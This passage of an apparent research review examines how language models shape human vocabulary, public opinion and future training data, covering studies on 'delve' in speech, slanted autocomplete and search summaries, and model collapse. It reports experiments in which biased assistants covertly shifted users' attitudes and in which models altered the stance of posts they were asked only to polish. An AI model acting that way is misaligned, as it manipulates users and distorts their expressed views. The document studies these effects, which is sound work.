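| Model never retrained | 80% | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Model retrained on Ann's and Bob's texts | 20% | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

Retraining removes the model's quirk because Ann and Bob keep adding their own preferences to the data. It doesn't restore the lost variety, since each of them still moves halfway towards a common style. A test of the model's average slant towards "delve" would show improvement over the rounds, while the two authors remained as similar as before. This assumes that Ann's and Bob's own preferences stay fixed. If they come to like "delve" for its own sake, the quirk can survive retraining.

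### Speech

Speech is better evidence of such a change than writing, because people in conversation cannot have a model edit their sentences first. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours in all. To find the words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had several versions of the model edit human texts such as abstracts, emails and student essays, and compared the edited texts with the originals. "Delve" ranked first. In preprint abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 multiplied the odds that the word appeared by more than 300.

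The researchers then needed to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a method that economists apply when a policy affects one region and no other region is a good match for it. For "delve" it works like this:

1. Choose about 100 "donor" words that are close to "delve" in meaning and that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.
2. Find the weighted average of donor words that best follows the use of "delve" in the four years before ChatGPT's release.
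3. Continue the same weighted average after the release and take the gap between it and "delve" as the effect.

Suppose the best match for "delve" gives one word a weight of three quarters and another a weight of one quarter. If those words later appear in 2% and 4% of talks, the control predicts 2.5% for "delve". If "delve" actually appears in 3.5%, the estimated effect is one percentage point.

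Yakura and colleagues checked the result by treating each donor word in turn as the one ChatGPT had affected. Hardly any donor word departed from its own control as much as "delve" (p = 0.010). They also tried false release dates, and the gap was largest with the real date. Use of many of the words most typical of ChatGPT, including "boast", "swift" and "meticulous", rose about 25% to 50% a year relative to their controls, in data up to May 2024. Use of others did not change, and none of the top words fell significantly.

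A synthetic control estimate of ChatGPT's effect on "delve" includes the effect of anything else that changed the word's use at about the same time without affecting the donor words. The method can account for a steady earlier trend, but not for a word that was about to catch on anyway. It also cannot show whether a speaker was reading from a script that ChatGPT had helped write, which is a serious concern with academic talks.

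To reduce that worry, the team kept only podcasts with at least two speakers and several exchanges between them. The rise of "delve" was significant in podcasts on education (p = 0.04), business (p = 0.04), and science and technology (p = 0.03), but not in those on religion or sport. This pattern fits the idea that exposure matters. But none of the p-values is below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for running five tests. The podcasts support the finding from the talks but are not strong evidence on their own.

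Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, ran a smaller study with a simpler comparison. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 mostly unscripted podcasts, largely on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 20 occurred in the podcasts. As a group, these 20 became significantly more common, by roughly 15% if one recalculates the weighted average from the published frequencies. A comparison group of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", did not change significantly in frequency.

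Only five individual words rose significantly: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". "Align" may have risen because of conversations about aligning AI with human values. "Realm" and "crucial", two supposed favourites of the models, fell significantly. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra "delve" in 40 episodes, which could be chance. The Lex Fridman podcast also contributed more words to the later period (3.61 million) than to the earlier one (2.25 million), so his guests' vocabulary counts for more after 2022.

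Anderson and colleagues doubt that they have shown causation. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and may have caught on as "touch base" and "awesome" once did. If so, the models reproduced an existing trend and perhaps amplified it. They suggest that a better test would follow individual speakers for years and record how much model-written text each of them encounters. They also note that the change in speech so far is much smaller than the one in scientific writing, and take this as a sign that direct editing accounts for most of the change in writing. That seems the most reasonable reading of both studies. Some of the words ChatGPT overuses have probably become a little more common in speech, and ChatGPT is a plausible cause.

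### Where the models got their words

Language models use some words more often than their training data would predict, and can pass these words on to people. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, trace this overuse to the human-feedback stage of training. They gave the first halves of almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before this stage and one from after it, and had each version continue the text. The base model used the verb "underscore" 4 times per million words and the tuned model 125 times. The tuned model also used 28 of the 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of AI more often than the base model did.

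The two versions differ in other ways too, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people like the words typical of the tuned model. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many of these words and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest chose the abstract with many of these words 52.4% of the time.

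Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their simplest test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis accounts for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about one and a half standard errors from an even split. The comparison of the two Llama versions is therefore stronger evidence than the ratings.

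If the explanation is right, a preference too slight for the annotators to notice became a large, measurable trait of the model, then spread to papers by people who had no contact with them. Juzek and Ward leave open why annotators would have this preference. The annotators may be younger than most readers, or they may skim unfamiliar texts and take certain words as a sign of quality. Some commentators have suggested that "delve" is more common in the annotators' varieties of English, but follow-up work has not confirmed this.

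People have also resisted some of these changes. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. The models may be part of the reason, because GPT-4o raises the odds of "delve" by a factor of only about 40. Writers may also have been embarrassed to use the word, since it had become a famous sign of AI writing. The performative feedback on "delve" turned negative once people noticed it. But Saad and Ting find that "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. People seem to correct the traits they recognise, much as a company corrects the traits it measures.

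### Questions that people no longer ask in public

A model can also change the data by giving people less reason to write. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

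Questions on the site shifted from basic towards advanced in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before the release to 6.7% in late 2025, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The total was shrinking over this period, and if it fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too.

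*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the number of questions on a question-and-answer site for developers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. AI assistants are an obvious possible cause, but the site had problems before they arrived. Its most experienced members wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022.

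The decline on Stack Overflow does not mean that people ask strangers for help less in general. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in Reddit posts seeking informational help. Stack Overflow may have been unusually exposed because ChatGPT is good at programming and it is easy to check whether code works.

The unevenness of the decline in questions matters more for the feedback loop than its total size. Model developers used Stack Overflow's pages to train earlier models, and OpenAI signed a partnership with the site in 2024. Han and colleagues find that easy questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had plenty of material, which are presumably the topics that models handle best. The feedback therefore differs between items, which is the condition under which Hardt's ranking can flip. Beginners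 who struggle with loops in their code probably now ask a chatbot, so their questions no longer reach the public record. Somebody who judged programmers' needs from the questions of 2025 would conclude that beginners hardly ever have this problem.

### Do words carry beliefs?

A person can pick up "delve" without accepting any claim about the world, so changes in vocabulary are weak evidence of changes in opinion. Thejaswi and colleagues explicitly limit their theory to linguistic form, excluding content and reasoning. But Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that a model which offers the same phrasings to millions of people also influences which ideas come to mind, and so may narrow perspectives and reasoning along with style. Anderson and colleagues worry that political or moral attitudes could "seep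 in" through repeated exposure, as words do.

Both arguments are plausible, particularly for words that contain a judgement. Someone who switches from "estate tax" to "death tax" has accepted part of the case against the tax. But the words in the speech studies are mostly neutral, and neither team measured what the speakers believed.

In the University of Southern California experiment, researchers trained classifiers to guess writers' political affiliation from their texts, then applied them to versions that a model had rewritten. The rewriting largely preserved the meaning of the texts, but the classifiers labelled more writers as Democrats, including some who were Republicans. An analyst who inferred public opinion from the rewritten texts would see a shift to the left even though no writer had changed party. To find out whether a model changes people's opinions, researchers have to ask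 people for their opinions before and after they use it.

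## Does a model's measured bias predict how public opinion will move?

A language model's slant score can predict a change in public opinion only if its users move towards that slant and those shifts add up across the population. Researchers can test the effect on individuals with randomised experiments. They rely on mathematical models and simulations for whole populations, because nobody has yet measured how a language model's bias spreads through a real social network.

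### Writing with a slanted assistant

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people and found that people adopt some of the opinions a writing assistant suggests to them. *Science Advances* published their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, in March 2026. The study extends an experiment from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a GPT-3 assistant that argued for one side.

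The newer experiments used a simple word processor that suggested ways to continue the writer's sentences, as many email programs do. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour such tests, and could accept them with the tab key. The rest read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to hide the purpose of the study.

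On a five-point scale, people who had seen the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who had written unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable. But people who turn down every suggestion presumably disagree with the suggestions more than average, which would hide a shift rather than create one.

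In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant ran on GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who began "In my view" on whether the death penalty should be illegal got a continuation saying that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinion weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's answers from before and after. Opinions moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's stayed the same.

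The team also warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Perhaps a general warning doesn't help people resist when each suggestion looks sensible. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

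The experiments don't show why opinions shifted. According to Dolan, the researchers consider three explanations:

- people adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written
- people infer their opinion from what they have just written
- the suggested arguments are simply easier to recall when the survey comes

*Reactive Writers* (2026) supports the recall explanation. It found that people who write with an AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the AI's ideas. Recall would also most easily explain why people who accepted no suggestions still changed their opinions. If it is the main cause, the effect should fade as people forget the arguments.

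### Reading a slanted summary

Many people see model-written text at the top of their search results without asking for it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

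Summaries of benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale compared with no summary, and summaries of harms lowered them by 0.40. The summaries contained only information already on the page, so the emphasis alone made the difference. The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were weaker. Summaries of harms moved both by about a third of a point, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Participants could not click on the results, and they answered the survey immediately.

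In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately introduced the bias. The results show that a strongly one-sided assistant can change people's opinions, but a commercial model in normal use is rarely so consistent. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced. They had 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's account of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

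GPT-4o's default summaries left readers 0.10 points more liberal than Wikipedia did, on a five-point scale. Instructing the model to frame the events from a liberal viewpoint raised the difference to 0.21 points. A conservative framing moved readers 0.11 points in the conservative direction, and the effect was mainly among those who were already conservative.

| Experiment | Origin of the slant | Shift as a share of the scale's range |
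|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, autocomplete | planted | almost 12% |
| Xu and colleagues, search summaries | planted | about 8% |
| Shu and colleagues, liberal framing | planted | about 5% |
| Shu and colleagues, default summaries | the model's own | 2.5% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different questions and control groups, but the comparison with Wikipedia is probably the most realistic. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a strike would otherwise have looked it up elsewhere, so the societal effect is the difference between the effects of the two sources. GPT-4o's liberal slant predicted the direction of the change in that comparison, although the change was small and Shu and colleagues tested only two events.

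### How strong and how lasting is the effect?

A slant score doesn't measure how persuasive a model is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems assigned to argue for positions on British policy were more persuasive than world-class debaters. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points and its advantage over the debaters disappeared, even though it was still arguing for the assigned positions. Persuasiveness also depends on format. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model.

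Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects, so the evidence on how long effects last comes from conversations in which an AI openly tries to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

But people use writing assistants repeatedly. Suppose each month of use shifts a person's opinion by the same amount, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total then levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times a single month's shift, and stays there while the person keeps using the assistant. The real total may be smaller, because someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from it. No experiment has yet followed people through months of ordinary use.

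Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Small shifts can matter in a close contest, but a vote is further removed from writing with autocomplete than a survey answer given minutes later. The weaker results for policy support in the search experiment suggest that some of the effect would not carry over to votes.

### What models do to the posts they edit

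A writing assistant can also affect people who never use it, because they read what its users publish. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave human-written texts on 13 contested topics to nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They asked the models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

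To measure how the model changed the texts, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. The classifiers score a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) based on its resemblance to human texts on each side. The directional bias is the average of the edited text's score minus the original's, which measures how far the model shifts people's texts towards one side. In the main analysis, the researchers excluded edited posts that had switched sides, on the reasonable assumption that users would notice and not publish them.

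All the models introduced directional biases. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The main analysis left out posts whose stance switched sides, but these mostly moved in the same directions. Gemma turned 61% of anti-feminist posts into posts that the classifiers scored as feminist, but switched only 0.4% of feminist posts to the opposite stance. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and 0.9%.

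Some of the measured bias may come from the scoring method. In one example, a user asks Hillary Clinton to stop emailing, professes love and promises to vote for her. The edited version says the same thing more cheerfully, and its score rises from 0.72 to 0.98, so the score partly reflects how clearly a text signals a side. That alone wouldn't create a directional bias, since clearer signals on both sides would cancel out. The team checked the method by telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the biases shifted as expected, which shows that the scores respond to slant. The classifiers might still give polished prose a small constant bonus for one side, and human raters could settle whether they do.

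### Stated opinions and editing bias

Most political tests measure the opinions a model states. To test whether these opinions predict editing bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for a statement on each topic and scored it with the same classifiers. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias.

That estimate is also imprecise. The main plot shows five models on six topics, and if those 30 points were independent, a correlation of .41 would have a 95% interval of roughly .06 to .67. The points are not really independent, because the models had similar opinions and biases. A company that switched from one of these models to another would often get much the same bias.

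The two measures had opposite signs on atheism, because the models spoke well of it when asked but made posts less favourable to it when editing them. One user wrote that Jesus was not dead because he had never been real, and Gemma returned a post about how the story of Jesus continues to inspire people. A possible explanation is that models soften mockery and add warmth when they "improve" a text. If people who defend atheism on Twitter often do it by mocking religion, such edits would weaken their posts' support for atheism. This tendency would also explain how one model could favour both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to explain with a left-right scale.

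If this is correct, the directional bias depends on how people on each side write, as well as on the model. The Twitter posts came from a 2016 dataset, and a model that softens rude posts would have a different bias in a population where the other side was ruder. This measurement therefore also assumes a fixed population. IssueBench would not detect this bias, even with its realistic prompts, because it tests what a model writes on request and not how it changes an opinion the user has already expressed.

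The bias can also come from the product rather than the model. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts xAI's model Grok for background. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and collected 1,170 explanatory claims. For posts in favour, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it.

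The team then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The bias was no longer statistically significant without the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. The audit covers one topic and 78 old posts, so its results may not hold for Grok in general. But a test of the same model without X's instructions would have missed the bias, and X could remove it by deleting a sentence.

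### From edited posts to public opinion

To work out what such biases do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions are numbers from 0 to 1. In each round, everyone reads their neighbours' posts and updates:

next opinion = s × initial opinion + (1 − s) × average of neighbours' posts.

Here s is stubbornness, the weight that a person keeps giving to their initial opinion. The average is weighted, since some neighbours have more influence than others. Without AI, a post shows the writer's actual opinion. With AI, the simplest version of the model is

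posted opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point.

The neutral point is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is the fraction of the way that each edit moves a text towards it. Putting the two equations together gives three terms:

- **Initial opinion**, with weight s, which pulls people back to where they started.
- **Social influence**, with weight m(1 − s), which pulls people towards what their neighbours actually think.
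- **AI bias**, with weight (1 − m)(1 − s), which pulls everyone towards the neutral point.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone. They prove that opinions in this version always settle down. If all people are equally stubborn and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average ends up higher or lower by

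shift = (1 − s) / [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)] × one-off bias,

where the one-off bias is the average change from editing everyone's initial opinion once.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the neutral point is 0.8, and each edit moves a text a tenth of the way there. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.53, so the one-off bias is 0.03. If s is 0.2, people who read posts at 0.53 move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. The AI then edits their posts from 0.524 to 0.552, and readers move to 0.541. The increases get smaller each round, and the average settles at 0.586. That is 0.086 above where it started, almost three times the one-off bias.

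If s is 0.8, people move to 0.506 in the first round and settle at 0.507. The AI and its measured bias are the same, but the effect is about a twelfth as large.

| Weight on initial opinion (s) | Multiplier | Final rise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.007 |

In this example, the network amplifies the bias if s is below about 0.47 and dampens it otherwise. No test of the AI can measure s, because s describes the public.

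Two models with the same one-off bias can also have different effects on the same public. Suppose a second AI has its neutral point at 0.6 and moves texts three tenths of the way there. Like the original AI, it turns 0.5 into 0.53, but with s at 0.2 the average settles only 0.055 higher, compared with 0.086 for the original. Its pull weakens sooner because the public quickly gets close to its neutral point. A test on texts from across the range of opinion could distinguish the two models, but a test that reports only the average bias cannot.

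The measured bias also changes as the public moves. Once the average has reached 0.586, each edit by the original AI adds 0.021 instead of 0.03. Someone who repeated the test on new posts would find that the bias had fallen by nearly a third, even though its effect on opinion was at its largest.

### Simulations on real networks

Real editing biases don't follow a straight line, and real people differ in stubbornness and influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated the process on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They modeled the AI with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. They gave users invented initial opinions, scattered around 0.25 and 0.75, and in the main runs let the AI edit every post by a fixed 60% of users.

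The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and topics with a larger bias generally ended up with a higher average. The shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when users were not stubborn and opinion was almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side. Some individuals on the Twitter and Google Plus networks never settled on an opinion, but the averages did.

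The measured bias can be a good guide to where opinion will move most, provided that the public is equally stubborn about every topic. The simulations meet this condition because they change the editing curve from topic to topic but keep the population the same. In reality, stubbornness probably differs a lot between topics. For example, if the bias is 0.03 on a topic where s is 0.8 and 0.01 on one where s is 0.2, and edits move texts a tenth of the way on both, then by the formula average opinion rises by 0.007 on the first topic and 0.029 on the second. Opinion moves about four times as far on the second topic even though the bias there is a third as large. Hardt's ranking flips under uneven feedback for a similar reason.

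### How realistic is the model?

The formula assumes that everyone's posts pass through the AI. If only one post in ten did, and everyone read the same mixture, the rise of 0.086 in the example would shrink to about 0.012. The share of posts edited by AI is hard to estimate and can change quickly. The paper's leading example of such editing was LinkedIn's tool for improving posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that the company removed the tool in July 2026, after more than two years, and replaced it with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice.

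Without the tool, people can still paste in text from a chatbot. The detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long posts on LinkedIn and 30% of short ones as entirely AI-generated, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The 60% in the simulations is therefore high for LinkedIn but not absurd. These figures are weak evidence about networks where people mostly write short remarks to friends. A fully generated post also differs from an AI-edited one because the user may not have had an opinion for the AI to shift.

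People can also stop using the AI as their opinions change. When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated users who were less likely to let the AI edit their posts if they had stronger opinions, the average opinion moved further in the direction of the AI's bias. This is possibly because the AI makes strong opposition sound even stronger, and its opponents lose that help when they stop using it. In the same simulations, the average moved less in the AI's direction if people became less stubborn when their neighbours disagreed with them. These results come from one set of invented opinions, but they show that even the direction of a correction can be hard to guess.

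Other assumptions probably make the predicted effect too large. Everyone in the model takes edited posts at face value, but real readers may discount a post that sounds like a chatbot or misjudge the person who posted it, a possibility *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates. Nobody in the model moves away from an opinion they dislike. The model also leaves out newspapers, elections and wars, which would compete with the AI for influence. The study had no human participants who could reject a biased edit, as LinkedIn users could.

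The model also assumes that a writer whose post the AI has edited keeps their own opinion until they read their neighbours' posts. In the autocomplete experiments, however, writers moved towards the assistant's position without reading what anyone else had written. If editing has a similar effect, the AI would influence writers as well as readers, and the formula would underestimate the shift.

Experiments with human groups support the basic idea of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, that people average what they hear with what they started out believing. But those experiments don't give a value of s for abortion on X or gun control on Facebook. The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so the average might take weeks or decades to settle. Because initial opinions never change in the model, the whole effect would eventually disappear if the AI were removed. In the example with s at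 0.2, a fifth of the remaining shift would vanish each round. This is consistent with the fading of persuasion in the month after a conversation, at least for adults with existing opinions. The model fits less well for teenagers who form their first opinion on a subject from posts that an AI has edited.

In the model, the AI's neutral point stays at 0.8 however far the public moves, although in practice developers may train the AI's successor on the edited posts.

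## What happens when new models are trained on text that older models helped write?

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from about 2% at the end of 2021. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated these shares from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the web and supplies much of the text used for pretraining. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

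AI text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. In the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central tier, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The share was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

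### Correcting for detector errors

Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share of flagged pages can be too high or too low. Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, which is roughly how the study's main detector performs in English. If it flags 27% of all pages, the true share p satisfies

0.27 = 0.72p + 0.045(1 − p),

so p is 0.225/0.675, or one third.

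Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, when hardly anyone published model-written text, so almost every flag on those pages must be a mistake. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged only two. They used texts with known authorship to estimate how much AI text the detectors miss. Their full statistical model also lets the false alarm rate vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

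The estimate of missed text is less reliable because those collections may not resemble the AI text on today's web. The main detector caught only 36% of the AI texts in languages other than English, and the models that wrote them date from around 2023. If text from newer models is harder to detect than the researchers allow for, the true share is above 24%.

### From pages to training data

A developer who trains on Common Crawl may train on more or less than 24% AI text. A page counts in full even if a model only edited it, so models may have supplied a smaller share of the words. But long pages supply more words, and 30% of pages with at least 300 words contained AI text, compared with 15% of the shortest pages. The study also leaves out very short pages and most social media, while developers add books, computer code and other sources.

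The share of AI text in a training set also depends heavily on how much old text the developer keeps. If a developer pooled all the crawls since 2019 in equal amounts, the growth rates above imply that only about 6% of the pages would contain AI text. But Visokay and colleagues cite an estimate that 35% of newly archived English pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

### How models lose rare content

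Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They attribute it mainly to the fact that every dataset is a finite sample.

Suppose an expression appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by its predecessor. The chance that none of those documents contains the expression is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data will never use the expression, and neither will its successors. The expression could also become more common by chance, so its expected frequency stays the same. But because a lost expression cannot return without outside data, eventually only one of several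 alternative expressions remains in use.

Each model in this example fits its data perfectly, so it also reproduces the gaps left by the previous round. Real models add further errors, because they may not be flexible enough to fit the data or training may not find the best fit.

The way products generate text can also reduce variety. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that common methods favour likely text over a faithful sample of what the model has learned. Suppose a model gives two phrasings probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the product squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to one, as one common setting does. The first phrasing then appears 84% of the time. If the next model learns from that output and the product uses the same setting, the figure rises to 97%, however large the training sample is.

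Shumailov and colleagues took a language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then trained each later generation on its predecessor's output, generated with a method that favours likely text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance got only slightly worse.

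Even without the original data, the damage had a limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that in an earlier version of this experiment, the error rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Collapse may be more serious in specialised fields. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes models trained repeatedly on generated clinical notes. By the third generation, their discharge instructions contained more template language than clinical content.

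### Keeping the human data

New web pages usually join the old ones rather than replace them, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training a series of small language models on short stories. In one, the researchers replaced the previous dataset with each model's output. In the other, they added the output to the existing data. Prediction error rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data.

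They explain the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds about the same squared error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the new batch is only 1/n of the data in round n, and it adds only 1/n² as much squared error as the first batch did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

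The experiment is weaker evidence about human writing than it seems, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, at a kindergarten reading level. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

Later theoretical results are mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions and with large enough datasets, models can avoid collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. Even without collapse, accumulating too much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, according to a finding cited in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

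An experiment that measured diversity directly was less reassuring. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a tiny model to write logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", because a computer can check whether they are correct. They kept all earlier data and added a new batch in each of 50 rounds. When a quarter of each batch was fresh data from the original source, diversity fell by about 11%. With 1% fresh data or none, it fell by about 36%.

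After an initial drop, the share of correct expressions rose even as the output became more uniform. A test of correctness alone would have shown the model improving. Briesch and colleagues ran each main experiment only once and sampled in a way that slightly favours likely text, so accumulation may not have caused all of the loss of diversity.

These studies disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. One image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Researchers who counted any increase in error as collapse said the model had collapsed, while others disagreed because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios, but that the threat to rare content is real. Their conclusion seems fair, and rare content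 matters a lot for a model's effect on society. A model could lose a minority dialect or an unusual political position with hardly any change in its average error.

Models can also become more alike. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study a network of models that train partly on one another's output. They prove that, under certain conditions, this exchange makes the models more similar even if each has its own source of real data. Their experiments used simple artificial data and small images, so the size of the effect for language models is unknown.

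### Does retraining correct a slant?

A model can keep all its variety and still have a slant. Hardt works out when new human text corrects that slant, again assuming unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly.

Suppose people write "death tax" instead of "estate tax" 30% of the time, but the first model does so 50% of the time, an error of 20 points. A quarter of the next round's data comes from that model, and the rest comes from people. The new model's figure is

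0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35%,

which leaves an error of 5 points. Another round with the same mixture reduces it to 1.25. In general, each round multiplies the error by the share of the data that comes from the previous model. If that share is 90%, the error still falls, but it takes ten rounds to get from 20 points to 7.

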